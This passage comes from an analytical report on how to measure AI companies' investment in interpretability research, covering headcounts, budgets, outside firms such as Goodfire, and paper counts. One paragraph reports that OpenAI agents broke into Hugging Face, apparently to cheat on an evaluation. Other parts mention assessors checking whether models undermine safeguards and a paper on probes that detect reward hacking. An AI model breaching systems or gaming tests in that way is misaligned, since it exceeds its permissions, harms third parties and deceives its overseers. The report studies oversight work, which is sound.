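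Author counts for each year from 2022 to 2026 are hard to compare because the papers changed as well as the team. Anthropic noted that its early papers, such as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), needed relatively little engineering, whereas the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet needed a great deal. A paper that needs more engineering will tend to have more authors, even if the company hires nobody. For 2026, the choice of paper could lower the count instead. The three short *Circuits Updates* notes described earlier have eight authors between them. Comparing those eight with the 35 of 2025 would wrongly suggest a collapse, because the notes are a different kind of document.

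The method works somewhat better for Google DeepMind. The December 2025 statement of its new direction has eight authors: Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Bilal Chughtai, Callum McDougall, János Kramár and Lewis Smith. Google DeepMind published it as an account of what the team had decided to do, so all eight very likely belonged to the team, and eight is a reasonable minimum for its size. The team may have had other members who didn't help write the statement, and the count omits anyone working on interpretability elsewhere in the company. *Agentic Interpretability*, another 2025 paper, lists Nanda and four co-authors who did not sign the December statement. Any of the four who worked at Google DeepMind would belong in a wider count of the whole company.

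OpenAI's interpretability researchers are harder to count because they work in several groups. Arb Research lists an interpretability team within OpenAI's Safety Systems group, but notes that the company's paper on "persona features", which traces some kinds of misbehaviour to features inside the model, "had a distinct author list". The circuits work on weight-sparse models came from yet another team. A wide count should include everyone named on all these papers, but that would bring in more part-time contributors than at any other company. The total would therefore be furthest from FTE for OpenAI, the company outsiders know least about.

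### Job advertisements

Companies have to describe their vacancies publicly, even when they don't describe their teams. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) categorizes the openings that leading developers advertised in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies. Within a year, its share of openings had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

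OpenAI had 21 openings for chip design, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its total. That implies about 700 openings, so OpenAI's percentage for research of all kinds amounts to around 50. Their analysis doesn't count interpretability separately, but it can have been only a small part of those 50.

Vacancies show where a company wants to grow, not how big its teams are. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 openings might be large and expanding or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement can produce ten hires or none. A falling research share of vacancies is also ambiguous, because research openings can grow while sales openings grow faster.

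Some job advertisements aren't for vacancies. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* has a full job description and a salary range, but also a note that no such position is open. A program that counted pages on the careers site would record a vacancy. The note is still useful, because in it Anthropic writes that it is "actively growing" the team's research engineers and scientists. The advertisement mentions the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, so Anthropic must have written it after March 2025. In mid-2024 the company had been looking for two managers for this team, and by the time of this advertisement it had either hired them or dropped the plan.

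### Who belongs in the count

Fellows are the simplest complication in counting researchers. The October 2026 note by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, for example, reports an Anthropic Fellows Program project that Ayonrinde led. The project is Anthropic's work, and leaving Ayonrinde out would understate the labour behind it. But fellows stay only temporarily, so a headcount that includes them depends on its date. Someone who spends four months on a full-time fellowship counts as one or zero in a headcount and as 0.33 in FTE over the year. Twelve such fellows would equal four permanent researchers in FTE, but adding all 12 to the headcount would make a team of 18 look two-thirds bigger.

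Staff who do interpretability work within another team cause larger errors, because a reorganisation can move a whole group at once. In December 2025, Arb Research listed two separate groups at Anthropic, Interpretability under Olah and Model Psychiatry under Lindsey. A year later, Lindsey set out the interpretability team's priorities. The groups may have merged, or Lindsey's may always have been part of the larger team. Either way, someone who counted only Olah's group in 2025 and the combined team in 2026 would report growth that did not come from hiring.

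Moves between developers can also mislead. Conmy, one of the eight people who signed Google DeepMind's statement, moved to Anthropic in 2026. The move shifted the gap between the two companies by two people, and it was proportionally larger for Google DeepMind, where Conmy was an eighth of the visible team. Jeff Wu and Leike had already moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, Leike as OpenAI's Superalignment team was breaking up. These three known arrivals from Anthropic's two main rivals suggest that it was an attractive place to do this kind of work, but the news covers famous researchers' moves and not ordinary hires, so reported moves can't show the net change in any team's size.

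AI agents raise the question of whether a headcount still measures what it did in 2022. Agents that run experiments overnight let a team do far more work with the same headcount and FTE. When Arb Research estimated the share of staff who work on safety, it jokingly labelled the row "Not counting the AIs". Google DeepMind already had an engineering group for automated alignment research in 2025, and researchers led by Samuel Marks had published work on agents that carry out alignment audits.

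It makes more sense to record agents as spending on computing power than to include them in the headcount. They could be converted into people, say by estimating how many hours a person would have needed for the same experiments, but nobody would have done many of those experiments by hand. An agent that tries 500 variations of a probe in one night has not replaced the researcher who would have tried five. The conversion rate would also change with every new model, so a series that included agents would mostly track model capability. With agents left out, however, a flat headcount after 2025 no longer implies a flat effort.

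### Best estimates by year

The table covers each developer's dedicated interpretability team, without fellows, agents or contributors from other teams.

| Developer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no figure | no figure | 18 in mid-year | roughly 25–50 | no figure |
| Google DeepMind | no figure | no figure | no figure | at least 8, probably under 40 | no figure |
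| OpenAI | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Meta | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| xAI | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Only Anthropic's 18 comes from the developer. The 25 for 2025 adds the seven posts the company was advertising in 2024, assuming it filled them and didn't shrink the team afterwards. The 50 is the LongtermWiki figure. The upper limit for Google DeepMind comes from the commenter's estimate of its whole safety team, in which interpretability was one of several groups. OpenAI certainly had interpretability researchers throughout, but the available numbers cover all its safety staff and differ by a factor of five. The 5 FTE for Meta also covers a whole safety group.

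Anthropic's row is the only one that shows whether a team grew or shrank. Its team very probably grew between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, to between 1.4 and almost 3 times its earlier size. There is no headcount for 2026, when the team changed its priorities.

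## Money, computing power and outside firms

A budget combines spending on staff, computing power and outside contracts in a single figure, whereas a headcount covers only staff. If every developer published its annual spending on interpretability, outsiders would have much less need to count authors and job advertisements.

Computing power should be reported separately from spending because its price keeps falling. A team with the same computing budget in 2022 and 2026 could run far more experiments in 2026, but spending figures would not show the increase. The best unit is the number of arithmetic operations, which a company can estimate from its job records. Counting the hours its chips ran would only partly solve the problem, since newer chips do more arithmetic per hour.

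Developers almost never publish spending or computing figures by research area, for both accounting and competitive reasons. US accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense but not to divide it by subject. Alphabet and Meta report R&D for the whole group, of which an interpretability team is a tiny part. Any split would also be partly arbitrary. If safety testers record a model's activations and interpretability researchers later train a probe on them, the cost of the recording could be charged to either budget. Labs also have reason to withhold the figures because rivals would value knowing how they divide their chips. At best, outsiders can put a lower limit on the computing power used for individual projects, such as a published dictionary.

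### Anthropic's share-offering documents

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies must submit before they sell shares to the public. On the cover, the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular amount of safety research, including interpretability.

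The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, highlighted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. These are company-wide totals, and none of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways includes an amount for safety or interpretability. Mowshowitz writes about AI safety so often that he would very likely have highlighted such a figure, so the filing probably has no prominent one, though it may contain a partial breakdown. Anthropic could afford far more interpretability research than any estimate of its team implies, but the amount it actually spends can't be worked out from these totals.

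Anthropic's company-wide totals are also so large that doubling or closing the interpretability team would not noticeably change them. If 50 interpretability researchers cost $1 million each per year, the $50 million total would be about 0.3% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

With that much cash, Anthropic will probably run short of chips and experienced researchers long before it runs short of money. Mowshowitz expects it to need even more computing power than it has already committed to. Chip time used for interpretability experiments is not available for model training or paying customers. Interpretability's share of computing power would therefore be a better indicator of the company's priorities than its share of spending.

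### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a safety research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". Interpretability was only one part of the programme, which also covered using AI to help supervise other AI. Even if OpenAI had delivered the full 20%, that figure would be only an upper limit on interpretability's share.

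The words "to date" limited OpenAI's 20% pledge to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If that was 10,000 chips, the team would have been due 2,000 of them for four years. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips by the end of that period, the team's share would have fallen to 2%. The pledge could also be read as a total to use up over the four years, or an average of 5% a year. In this example, that would be 500 chips, and eventually 0.5% of OpenAI's computing power. "Secured" was also vague, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. People who remembered only the headline would have thought that a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would go to safety indefinitely.

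The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount it could reasonably have expected. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company may have grievances. But Leike also complained publicly that month that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Neither account gives the amount of computing power the team used, so the share it received is unknown.

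Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024, less than a year into the four-year programme, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. That may have been true of the people who stayed, but it is hard to believe the effort continued at the same strength without either leader. In June OpenAI published a large sparse autoencoder study of GPT-4 by members of the former team. Measured by publications, OpenAI's investment in interpretability would therefore have appeared to rise a month after the team was dissolved.

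An analyst who entered the pledged 20% for 2023 and zero for 2024 would be wrong in both years, because the team never received the 20% and some of its former members continued related work at OpenAI. Investment probably fell, but by much less than those entries suggest. A pledge is evidence of what a company wanted to do, or wanted people to think it would do, and belongs in the record with its date and exact wording. It should not be treated as a figure for investment until someone reports how much the team used.

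### Goodfire and its backers

Developers can also invest in interpretability companies or bring them in to work on their models. The best-documented case is Goodfire, which Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded in 2024. McGrath had led a research team at Google DeepMind, and other staff came from OpenAI. Goodfire does its own research and sells a platform that lets customers examine and change what happens inside their models.

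Anthropic backed Goodfire early. Goodfire was one of the first companies funded by the Anthology Fund, which Menlo Ventures runs with Anthropic, according to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. In 2025 Anthropic also joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round, making its first direct investment in another company. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

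Anthropic reportedly contributed $1 million to that round. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names nine investors in the new round, not including Anthropic, though the list ends with "and others". The round brought Goodfire's total funding to $209 million, according to Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. If the $1 million figure is right, Anthropic's direct investment came to less than half a percent of the total. News stories that call Goodfire "Anthropic-backed" are accurate but could easily suggest that Anthropic pays for much of its research.

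OpenAI explored buying Goodfire after its own AI agents got out of control. In July 2026, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. While staff were trying to understand this and other breaches, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They considered a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

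The talks covered a possible partnership as well as a purchase. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who had been at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. Cammarata thinks individual neurons are much easier to interpret than most of the field believes. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. The $5 billion therefore adds nothing to OpenAI's investment. There is even less reason to count it than the Superalignment pledge, since OpenAI never promised to spend it.

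### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. Depending on the assessment, they can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). The agreement would matter even if OpenAI paid Goodfire nothing, because such access is a form of investment that money can't easily buy.

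Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use its platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main job is to monitor training runs, diagnose problems in them and improve alignment. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish what it learns "as the collaboration progresses".

Apollo Research's terms are more like those of an auditor. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether models try to undermine the safeguards meant to control them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything it learned only from conversations with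 employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can disclose a refusal to confirm.

OpenAI's short description of Goodfire's work includes no set number of reports and no deadline. A discovery that helps OpenAI fix a training run might therefore stay inside the company for a long time, or permanently. Findings that are published may also appear late, because OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could be using interpretability much more in 2027 even if lists of papers show little sign of it.

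The programme as a whole is smaller than the one Altman promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI may be right on all three points, but the access to record for 2026 is what the assessors got in November.

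Goodfire is the only one of the four organisations that OpenAI brought in specifically to do interpretability. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some of this work may involve model internals, and those parts would belong in a broad count of interpretability work.

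### Rising demand or a weak team

OpenAI's decision to approach Goodfire could mean that it was investing more in interpretability, or that its own team couldn't do the job. The timing is one argument for the second explanation. OpenAI's leaders went to the outside company during a security crisis to find out why OpenAI's models had misbehaved, and they were especially interested in the work of a former OpenAI employee. By then, OpenAI had also lost Saunders, Wu and Leike, along with the rest of the Superalignment team's leadership.

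The price points the same way. For $5 billion, OpenAI could pay 500 researchers $1 million a year for ten years. Considering a purchase instead suggests that it wanted a working team immediately, or that it didn't think it could hire enough good people at any reasonable salary. (The comparison is rough, because the price would also have bought Goodfire's software and its business, and OpenAI might have paid largely in shares.)

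But hiring an outside firm doesn't prove that the internal team is weak. OpenAI's own researchers had published the weight-sparse circuits work only a year earlier. Anthropic, which has the largest known interpretability team, also invested in Goodfire. A company that wants independent checks also has to use outsiders, however good its own staff are.

That last defence works better for Apollo than for Goodfire, because independent assessors mainly serve people outside the company, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. Companies usually hire contractors for debugging when they lack enough people with the right skills or tools, so Goodfire's role is better evidence of a gap at OpenAI than the other three assessments are.

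The most likely explanation is that the breaches sharply increased OpenAI's demand for interpretability and that its own researchers were too few or too specialised to meet it quickly. The deal is almost no evidence of how good those researchers are. The increase in actual investment could also be small so far, since the agreement might involve three Goodfire researchers or thirty.

### Counting outside work once

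Under the OECD's manual, outside workers who join a company's own research projects count as its external research staff, listed separately from its employees. If an outside firm runs a self-contained project and delivers the results, that firm counts the staff and the client records only the payment. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so OpenAI should count the time they spend there under external research staff.

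Suppose Goodfire has 40 full-time researchers and sends six of them to OpenAI for four months. Six people for a third of a year make 2 FTE, so the correct entries are 2 for OpenAI's external staff and 38 for Goodfire, a total of 40. Adding all six to OpenAI's headcount while leaving Goodfire at 40 would make the total six too high.

When Anthropic buys shares in Goodfire, Goodfire spends the cash on salaries and chips, so counting both the purchase and the spending would count the same dollars twice. The spending should be attributed to Goodfire. Anthropic's stake is an asset, and is better treated as a sign of interest than as part of its research budget. If OpenAI pays Goodfire, those payments should likewise be counted only once in a total for the field, as either OpenAI's spending or Goodfire's.

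Counting a paper's authors raises the same problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward instead of doing the task as intended. It has 18 authors, all from Goodfire, and came out two months before the agreement with OpenAI. Crediting all 18 to both Anthropic, as an investor, and OpenAI, as a client, would add 36 researchers to the two companies' combined total, though neither company's staff did the work.

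A completed purchase would have been harder to account for. When the deal closed, OpenAI's interpretability headcount would have jumped and Goodfire's would have dropped to zero. OpenAI's increase would have been real, because it would have taken on the salaries and gained control of what the team studied, but the number of people in the field as a whole would not have changed.

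## Counting papers

Anthropic published seven, 12 or 19 interpretability papers between January 2022 and July 2024, depending on who counts and how, and all three figures are defensible. Papers are still the most convenient output to count because they have dates and names and are mostly free to read. Several groups have used them to compare AI developers, but each followed different rules, so one group's totals are hard to compare with another's.

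### How the rules change the answer

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website, so a search of conference proceedings will miss much of its work. A search of company websites will miss papers that employees wrote with outsiders and published elsewhere. Searching titles for keywords will miss papers with unusual titles. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, avoided this last problem by looking for groups of papers linked by citations, then checking which groups contained a lot of work on interpretability or two other safety topics. But new research can't form such a group until people start citing it.

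Counts also depend on what qualifies as a paper. Some counters accept only peer-reviewed work, while Arb Research includes blog posts. Anthropic's team publishes long studies, essays, "preliminary notes" and the informal *Circuits Updates*, so this can be the most important choice in counting its papers.

Attributing papers to developers is harder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, has more than 25 authors. The first author was at Apollo Research, three were at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Crediting only the first author's employer gives neither developer any credit for this paper. Crediting every organisation with an author on it gives both developers a whole paper, so adding their totals counts it twice. Dividing the credit in proportion to each organisation's authors gives Anthropic about a tenth of a paper and Google DeepMind slightly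 less. The proportional rule seems the fairest guide to effort, though it treats an author who worked on the paper for a week the same as one who worked on it for a year.

The total also depends on which categories are counted. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers from 2025 under sparse coding (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders), 12 under data attribution, three under causal abstraction and three under pragmatic interpretability. Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, which can explain the behaviour without explaining the computation. It is therefore debatable whether the data attribution papers, about a fifth of the 62 in these four categories, belong in an interpretability count.

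By the same figures, some kinds of interpretability research seem to produce far more papers per person than others. Dividing paper counts by Arb Research's staff estimates for 2025 gives 0.4 to 0.9 papers per person for sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and 0.1 or fewer for pragmatic work. Part of this gap must come from the labelling, because the pragmatic label was new and the reviewers probably put a lot of relevant work under other labels. But if even half of the gap is real, a team that moved from autoencoders to practical problems, as Google DeepMind's did, would publish fewer papers even if it kept all its staff.

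Counts over several years also need a baseline. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports about 5,000 papers at three big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2022 and about 12,300 in 2025. If a company doubled its interpretability papers at those conferences over the same period, its count would have grown more slowly than the conferences' total.

### The 2024 baseline

The most useful historical count comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers safety papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the companies' websites by hand and searched titles by keyword on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or its first author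 listed the company as an affiliation.

The researchers then assigned each paper to the single best-fitting category and used a language model to check their decisions. They left out Google Brain papers from before April 2023, when Google Brain merged with DeepMind. The merger could therefore raise Google DeepMind's count from that month on even if neither group changed what it was doing.

The total was 80 papers, of which 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability. The first version of the study included only 61 because of an error in the code.

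| | First version | Corrected version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 61 | 80 | +31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability papers | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| Interpretability's share | 28% | 24% | −4 percentage points |
| Anthropic's interpretability papers | 12 | not updated | unknown |

Fixing the code added 19 papers to the count, only two of them about interpretability (assuming the correction didn't also move papers between categories). This raised the number of interpretability papers and lowered their share, though the research the companies had published was the same.

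The corrected text still credits Anthropic with 12 out of 17 interpretability papers, a figure from the first version that evidently wasn't updated. Anthropic's share of the corrected total of 19 is between 63%, if it wrote neither of the two added papers, and 74%, if it wrote both. The old figure of 71% falls within that range, so the error matters little, but 12 out of 19 is not a reliable share because the 12 was counted before the two papers were added. IAPS's page for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still gives the old total of 61, which makes it easy to confuse the two versions.

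Even the corrected 24% probably overstates interpretability's share of the companies' safety work. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing interpretability research raises relatively few problems, whereas publishing research on resisting attacks can help attackers. If companies withhold more of their other safety research, interpretability will make up a larger share of the safety research they publish than of the safety research they do.

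Arthur Conmy, then at Google DeepMind, made a more serious complaint in the comments under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study. Conmy estimated that the dataset missed about half of the company's mechanistic interpretability output. Conmy listed three missing papers, two more that would qualify under a broad definition, and two blog posts that Conmy considered comparable to the *Circuits Updates*. Delaney and colleagues had included the *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic's website linked to them as papers.

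Delaney replied that most of the missing papers didn't turn up in either search, because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. Adding them afterwards would have been ad hoc and would have treated the companies inconsistently. Delaney also preferred to let each company decide what it calls a paper.

It was reasonable not to correct one company's list by hand, because nobody had checked the other two lists as closely. Letting companies decide what counts as a paper seems harder to defend. Anthropic's informal notes were counted and similar Google DeepMind posts were not, based on how each company labels its web pages. Regardless of these choices, a search that misses half of one company's output can't be used to compare companies.

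### Later counts

The counts that followed cover more papers, but none of them gives a usable series of interpretability papers for each developer.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues, corrected | January 2022 – July 2024 | 80 safety papers from three companies | 19 papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 – March 2025 | 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439, from five companies and six universities | One of eight categories, with numbers only in charts |
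| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | 2016–2025 | 378 publications of all kinds from three companies | Not separated |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2019–2026 | 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 at three conferences | 657 papers for the whole field |

Strauss, Moure and colleagues took most of the papers for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. OpenAlex contained nothing by Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then divided credit for each paper among institutions by how many of its authors worked at each. This cut the companies' safety and reliability papers from 383 to 255, so about a third of the raw total was the work of co-authors elsewhere.

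Their category is "Interpretability and Transparency", which includes any method of making AI systems easier to understand. This is broader than even the wide count used here, since a method can qualify without involving a model's internals. But the search for papers from OpenAlex was too narrow, because it required a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. That would exclude much interpretability research on models that process images. The charts also omit the numbers for any institution with fewer than ten papers in a category, after adjustment for authorship. Anthropic had only 62 papers of every kind after that adjustment, so a missing number would be unsurprising and wouldn't mean much.

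*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A Gemini model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis found a clear fall in Anthropic's safety share and a rise in OpenAI's, which surprised its author.

This can't be evidence that Anthropic cut interpretability, because the figures don't separate interpretability from other safety work. The author also suggests an innocent explanation, that the part of Anthropic working on products such as Claude Code had started publishing more. Titles are also weak evidence of a paper's topic. *Softmax Linear Units* is a 2022 Anthropic paper on interpretability, but a classifier would have trouble telling that from the title. Companies are also much more selective about what they put on a blog than what they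 list in an index of papers, so the Google DeepMind figures are not comparable with the other two.

The 2026 conference tracker, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, is the largest of these efforts. It used a language model to screen the title and abstract of every paper accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and to sort the safety papers into 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 28% of the safety papers. A second pass tried to identify the organisations behind each safety paper.

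Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers and had at least one author on another 65, for a total of 107. The number of papers it led better reflects what the company itself set out to do, while the total also reflects its employees' habit of mentoring and collaborating. OpenAI had at least one author on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51.

The ranking by lead organisation is also fragile. MATS comes first with 48 papers, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, is second with 46. But the classifier was designed to credit non-companies more leniently than companies such as Google DeepMind, and it gave Mila some papers that Mila members had only co-authored or mentored. The tracker's creators also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

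None of these company figures is for interpretability alone. The tracker's data are public, so someone could count the interpretability papers by company. That count would still exclude preprints and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research, according to the tracker. Leaving them out would severely undercount Anthropic's research.

### A count for 2022 to 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team keeps a dated list of its publications. The table uses RSS Parrot's copy of the list, which runs to 6 July 2026. The top row includes everything on the list. The middle row leaves out the *Circuits Updates*. The bottom row also leaves out essays, tools and anything the team calls a note or an update in its one-line description.

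| Anthropic's interpretability team | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 6 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything listed | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 6 |
| Without *Circuits Updates* | 4 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Full studies only | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The top row shows the team's output more than tripling between 2022 and 2024, while the bottom row shows it falling by two thirds. The *Circuits Updates*, which began in May 2023, made up eight of the 13 items in 2024. Three others were "preliminary notes" and one was an essay of "opinionated thoughts". The only full study that year was the one on Claude 3 Sonnet.

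That one study took far more engineering than the team's early papers, and the team was hiring. The strictest paper count is therefore lowest in a year when investment was almost certainly higher than in 2022. One very large project can have this effect on any count that weights all papers equally.

The rise in 2025 is better evidence, because all three rows show it and it fits the growth in the team's estimated headcount. It may still exaggerate the growth, since some 2025 studies presumably drew on work from 2024.

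The 2026 figures cover only half a year, and they show no sign of a decline from the same period of 2025. By 6 July 2025 the team had also published six items, four of them outside the *Circuits Updates*. The number of full studies rose from two in the first half of 2025 to three in the first half of 2026. The other 13 items of 2025 came after 6 July, including five in the last eight days of that month. Doubling the six items to estimate the total for 2026 would therefore assume a steady pace, which the team has never kept.

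Informal updates complicate the count whether they are included or excluded. The July 2024 update covers five separate topics but counts as one item. Some updates summarize work published in full elsewhere. In June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson briefly described their new autoencoder and referred readers to a full paper, so including both would count the project twice. Ayonrinde and Lindsey did much the same in October, with the full version on a public forum. Their note came out after the copied list ends and brings the known total for 2026 to seven. Excluding every update avoids the double counting but can miss a study whose full version is somewhere the counter didn't look.

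The best compromise for a total is to count projects. An update that summarises a longer paper counts together with that paper, and an update that stands alone goes into a separate row. Someone has to open every item to do this, which is probably why the larger studies haven't done it.

No comparable list is available for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so their counts are minimums. A paper counts here if it uses a model's internals and the company's researchers wrote or helped write it. A paper and its announcement count as one.

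| Known full studies | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | no count | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 2 | no count |
| Google DeepMind | no count | at least 2 | at least 3 | no count | no count |

OpenAI's papers are the 2023 work on explaining neurons, the 2024 autoencoder study of GPT-4, and two from 2025, one on "persona features" and one on weight-sparse models. Google DeepMind's are the five that Conmy listed, including the two that count only under a broad definition. "No count" doesn't mean zero. Google DeepMind, for example, is very unlikely to have stopped publishing in 2025, when its team was active enough to announce a change of direction.

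Counting announcements as papers would inflate OpenAI's row. In 2023 the company published a paper and an announcement with the same title, so a search of its website could double that year's count. Arb Research's list of OpenAI's 2025 output has separate entries for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, both by Miles Wang and colleagues. The second is OpenAI's announcement of the first, and counting both would raise the 2025 count from two papers to three.

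Google DeepMind's row is most informative for the period that Delaney and colleagues covered. Their first version counted 12 interpretability papers from Anthropic and five from the other two companies combined. If Conmy was right that the search had missed about half of Google DeepMind's output, and three papers that met the strict definition were missing, then the search had found about three, and Anthropic appeared to lead Google DeepMind by about 12 to three.

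If only full studies count, Anthropic's list has seven for those 31 months, and Google DeepMind has about six with the missing papers restored. Both of these counts probably miss papers by other teams at the same companies. If informal updates, blog posts and the broader papers also count, Anthropic has 19 and Google DeepMind about ten. Anthropic leads in every version, but its lead ranges from negligible to fourfold. The published figure of 12 out of 17 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was investing several times as much as Google DeepMind before mid-2024.

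### Splitting and weighting

In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea took the small number of company papers as evidence that most safety research happens outside the top labs. Ryan Greenblatt agreed that outside research looked competitive, but said counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy" for finding out. The usual objection to counting papers is that a team can publish the same work as one long study or ten short papers, and the short papers count for ten times as much.

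Companies probably rarely game their paper counts deliberately, because they gain little from impressing the few people who count. But differences in how teams divide their work into papers can distort the numbers just as badly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, examines the model's mechanisms in many contexts. If the team had published ten of those investigations separately, its count of full studies for 2025 would have risen from nine to 18. The team also released a companion paper describing the method on the same day, and counting the two papers as one project would reduce the total from nine to eight.

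One proposed remedy is to weight each paper by its number of authors. A project by 12 people then scores 12 whether it is published as one paper or as three papers with four different authors each, so splitting gains nothing. But if all 12 people sign all three papers, the project scores 36. Counting each person only once a year fixes that, but it turns the paper count into a rough headcount, with all the problems of estimating staff from author lists. The proportional method that Strauss and colleagues used doesn't address splitting, because it divides the credit for each paper among institutions but still counts every paper as one, however large or small.

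Weighting papers by length would give *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* far more credit than a one-topic update, which seems right, but it would also reward padding, which language models have made very easy. Conferences limit paper length, while Anthropic's team publishes on web pages with no limit, so a comparison by length would favour Anthropic for reasons unrelated to how much research it does.

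Counting citations, which at least depend on other people's judgement, gives a considerably different picture. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, Google DeepMind had almost 16 times as many papers on generative AI as Anthropic, after adjustment for authorship, but only 8.5 times as many citations. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, compared with 131 for Anthropic's and 72 for Google DeepMind's.

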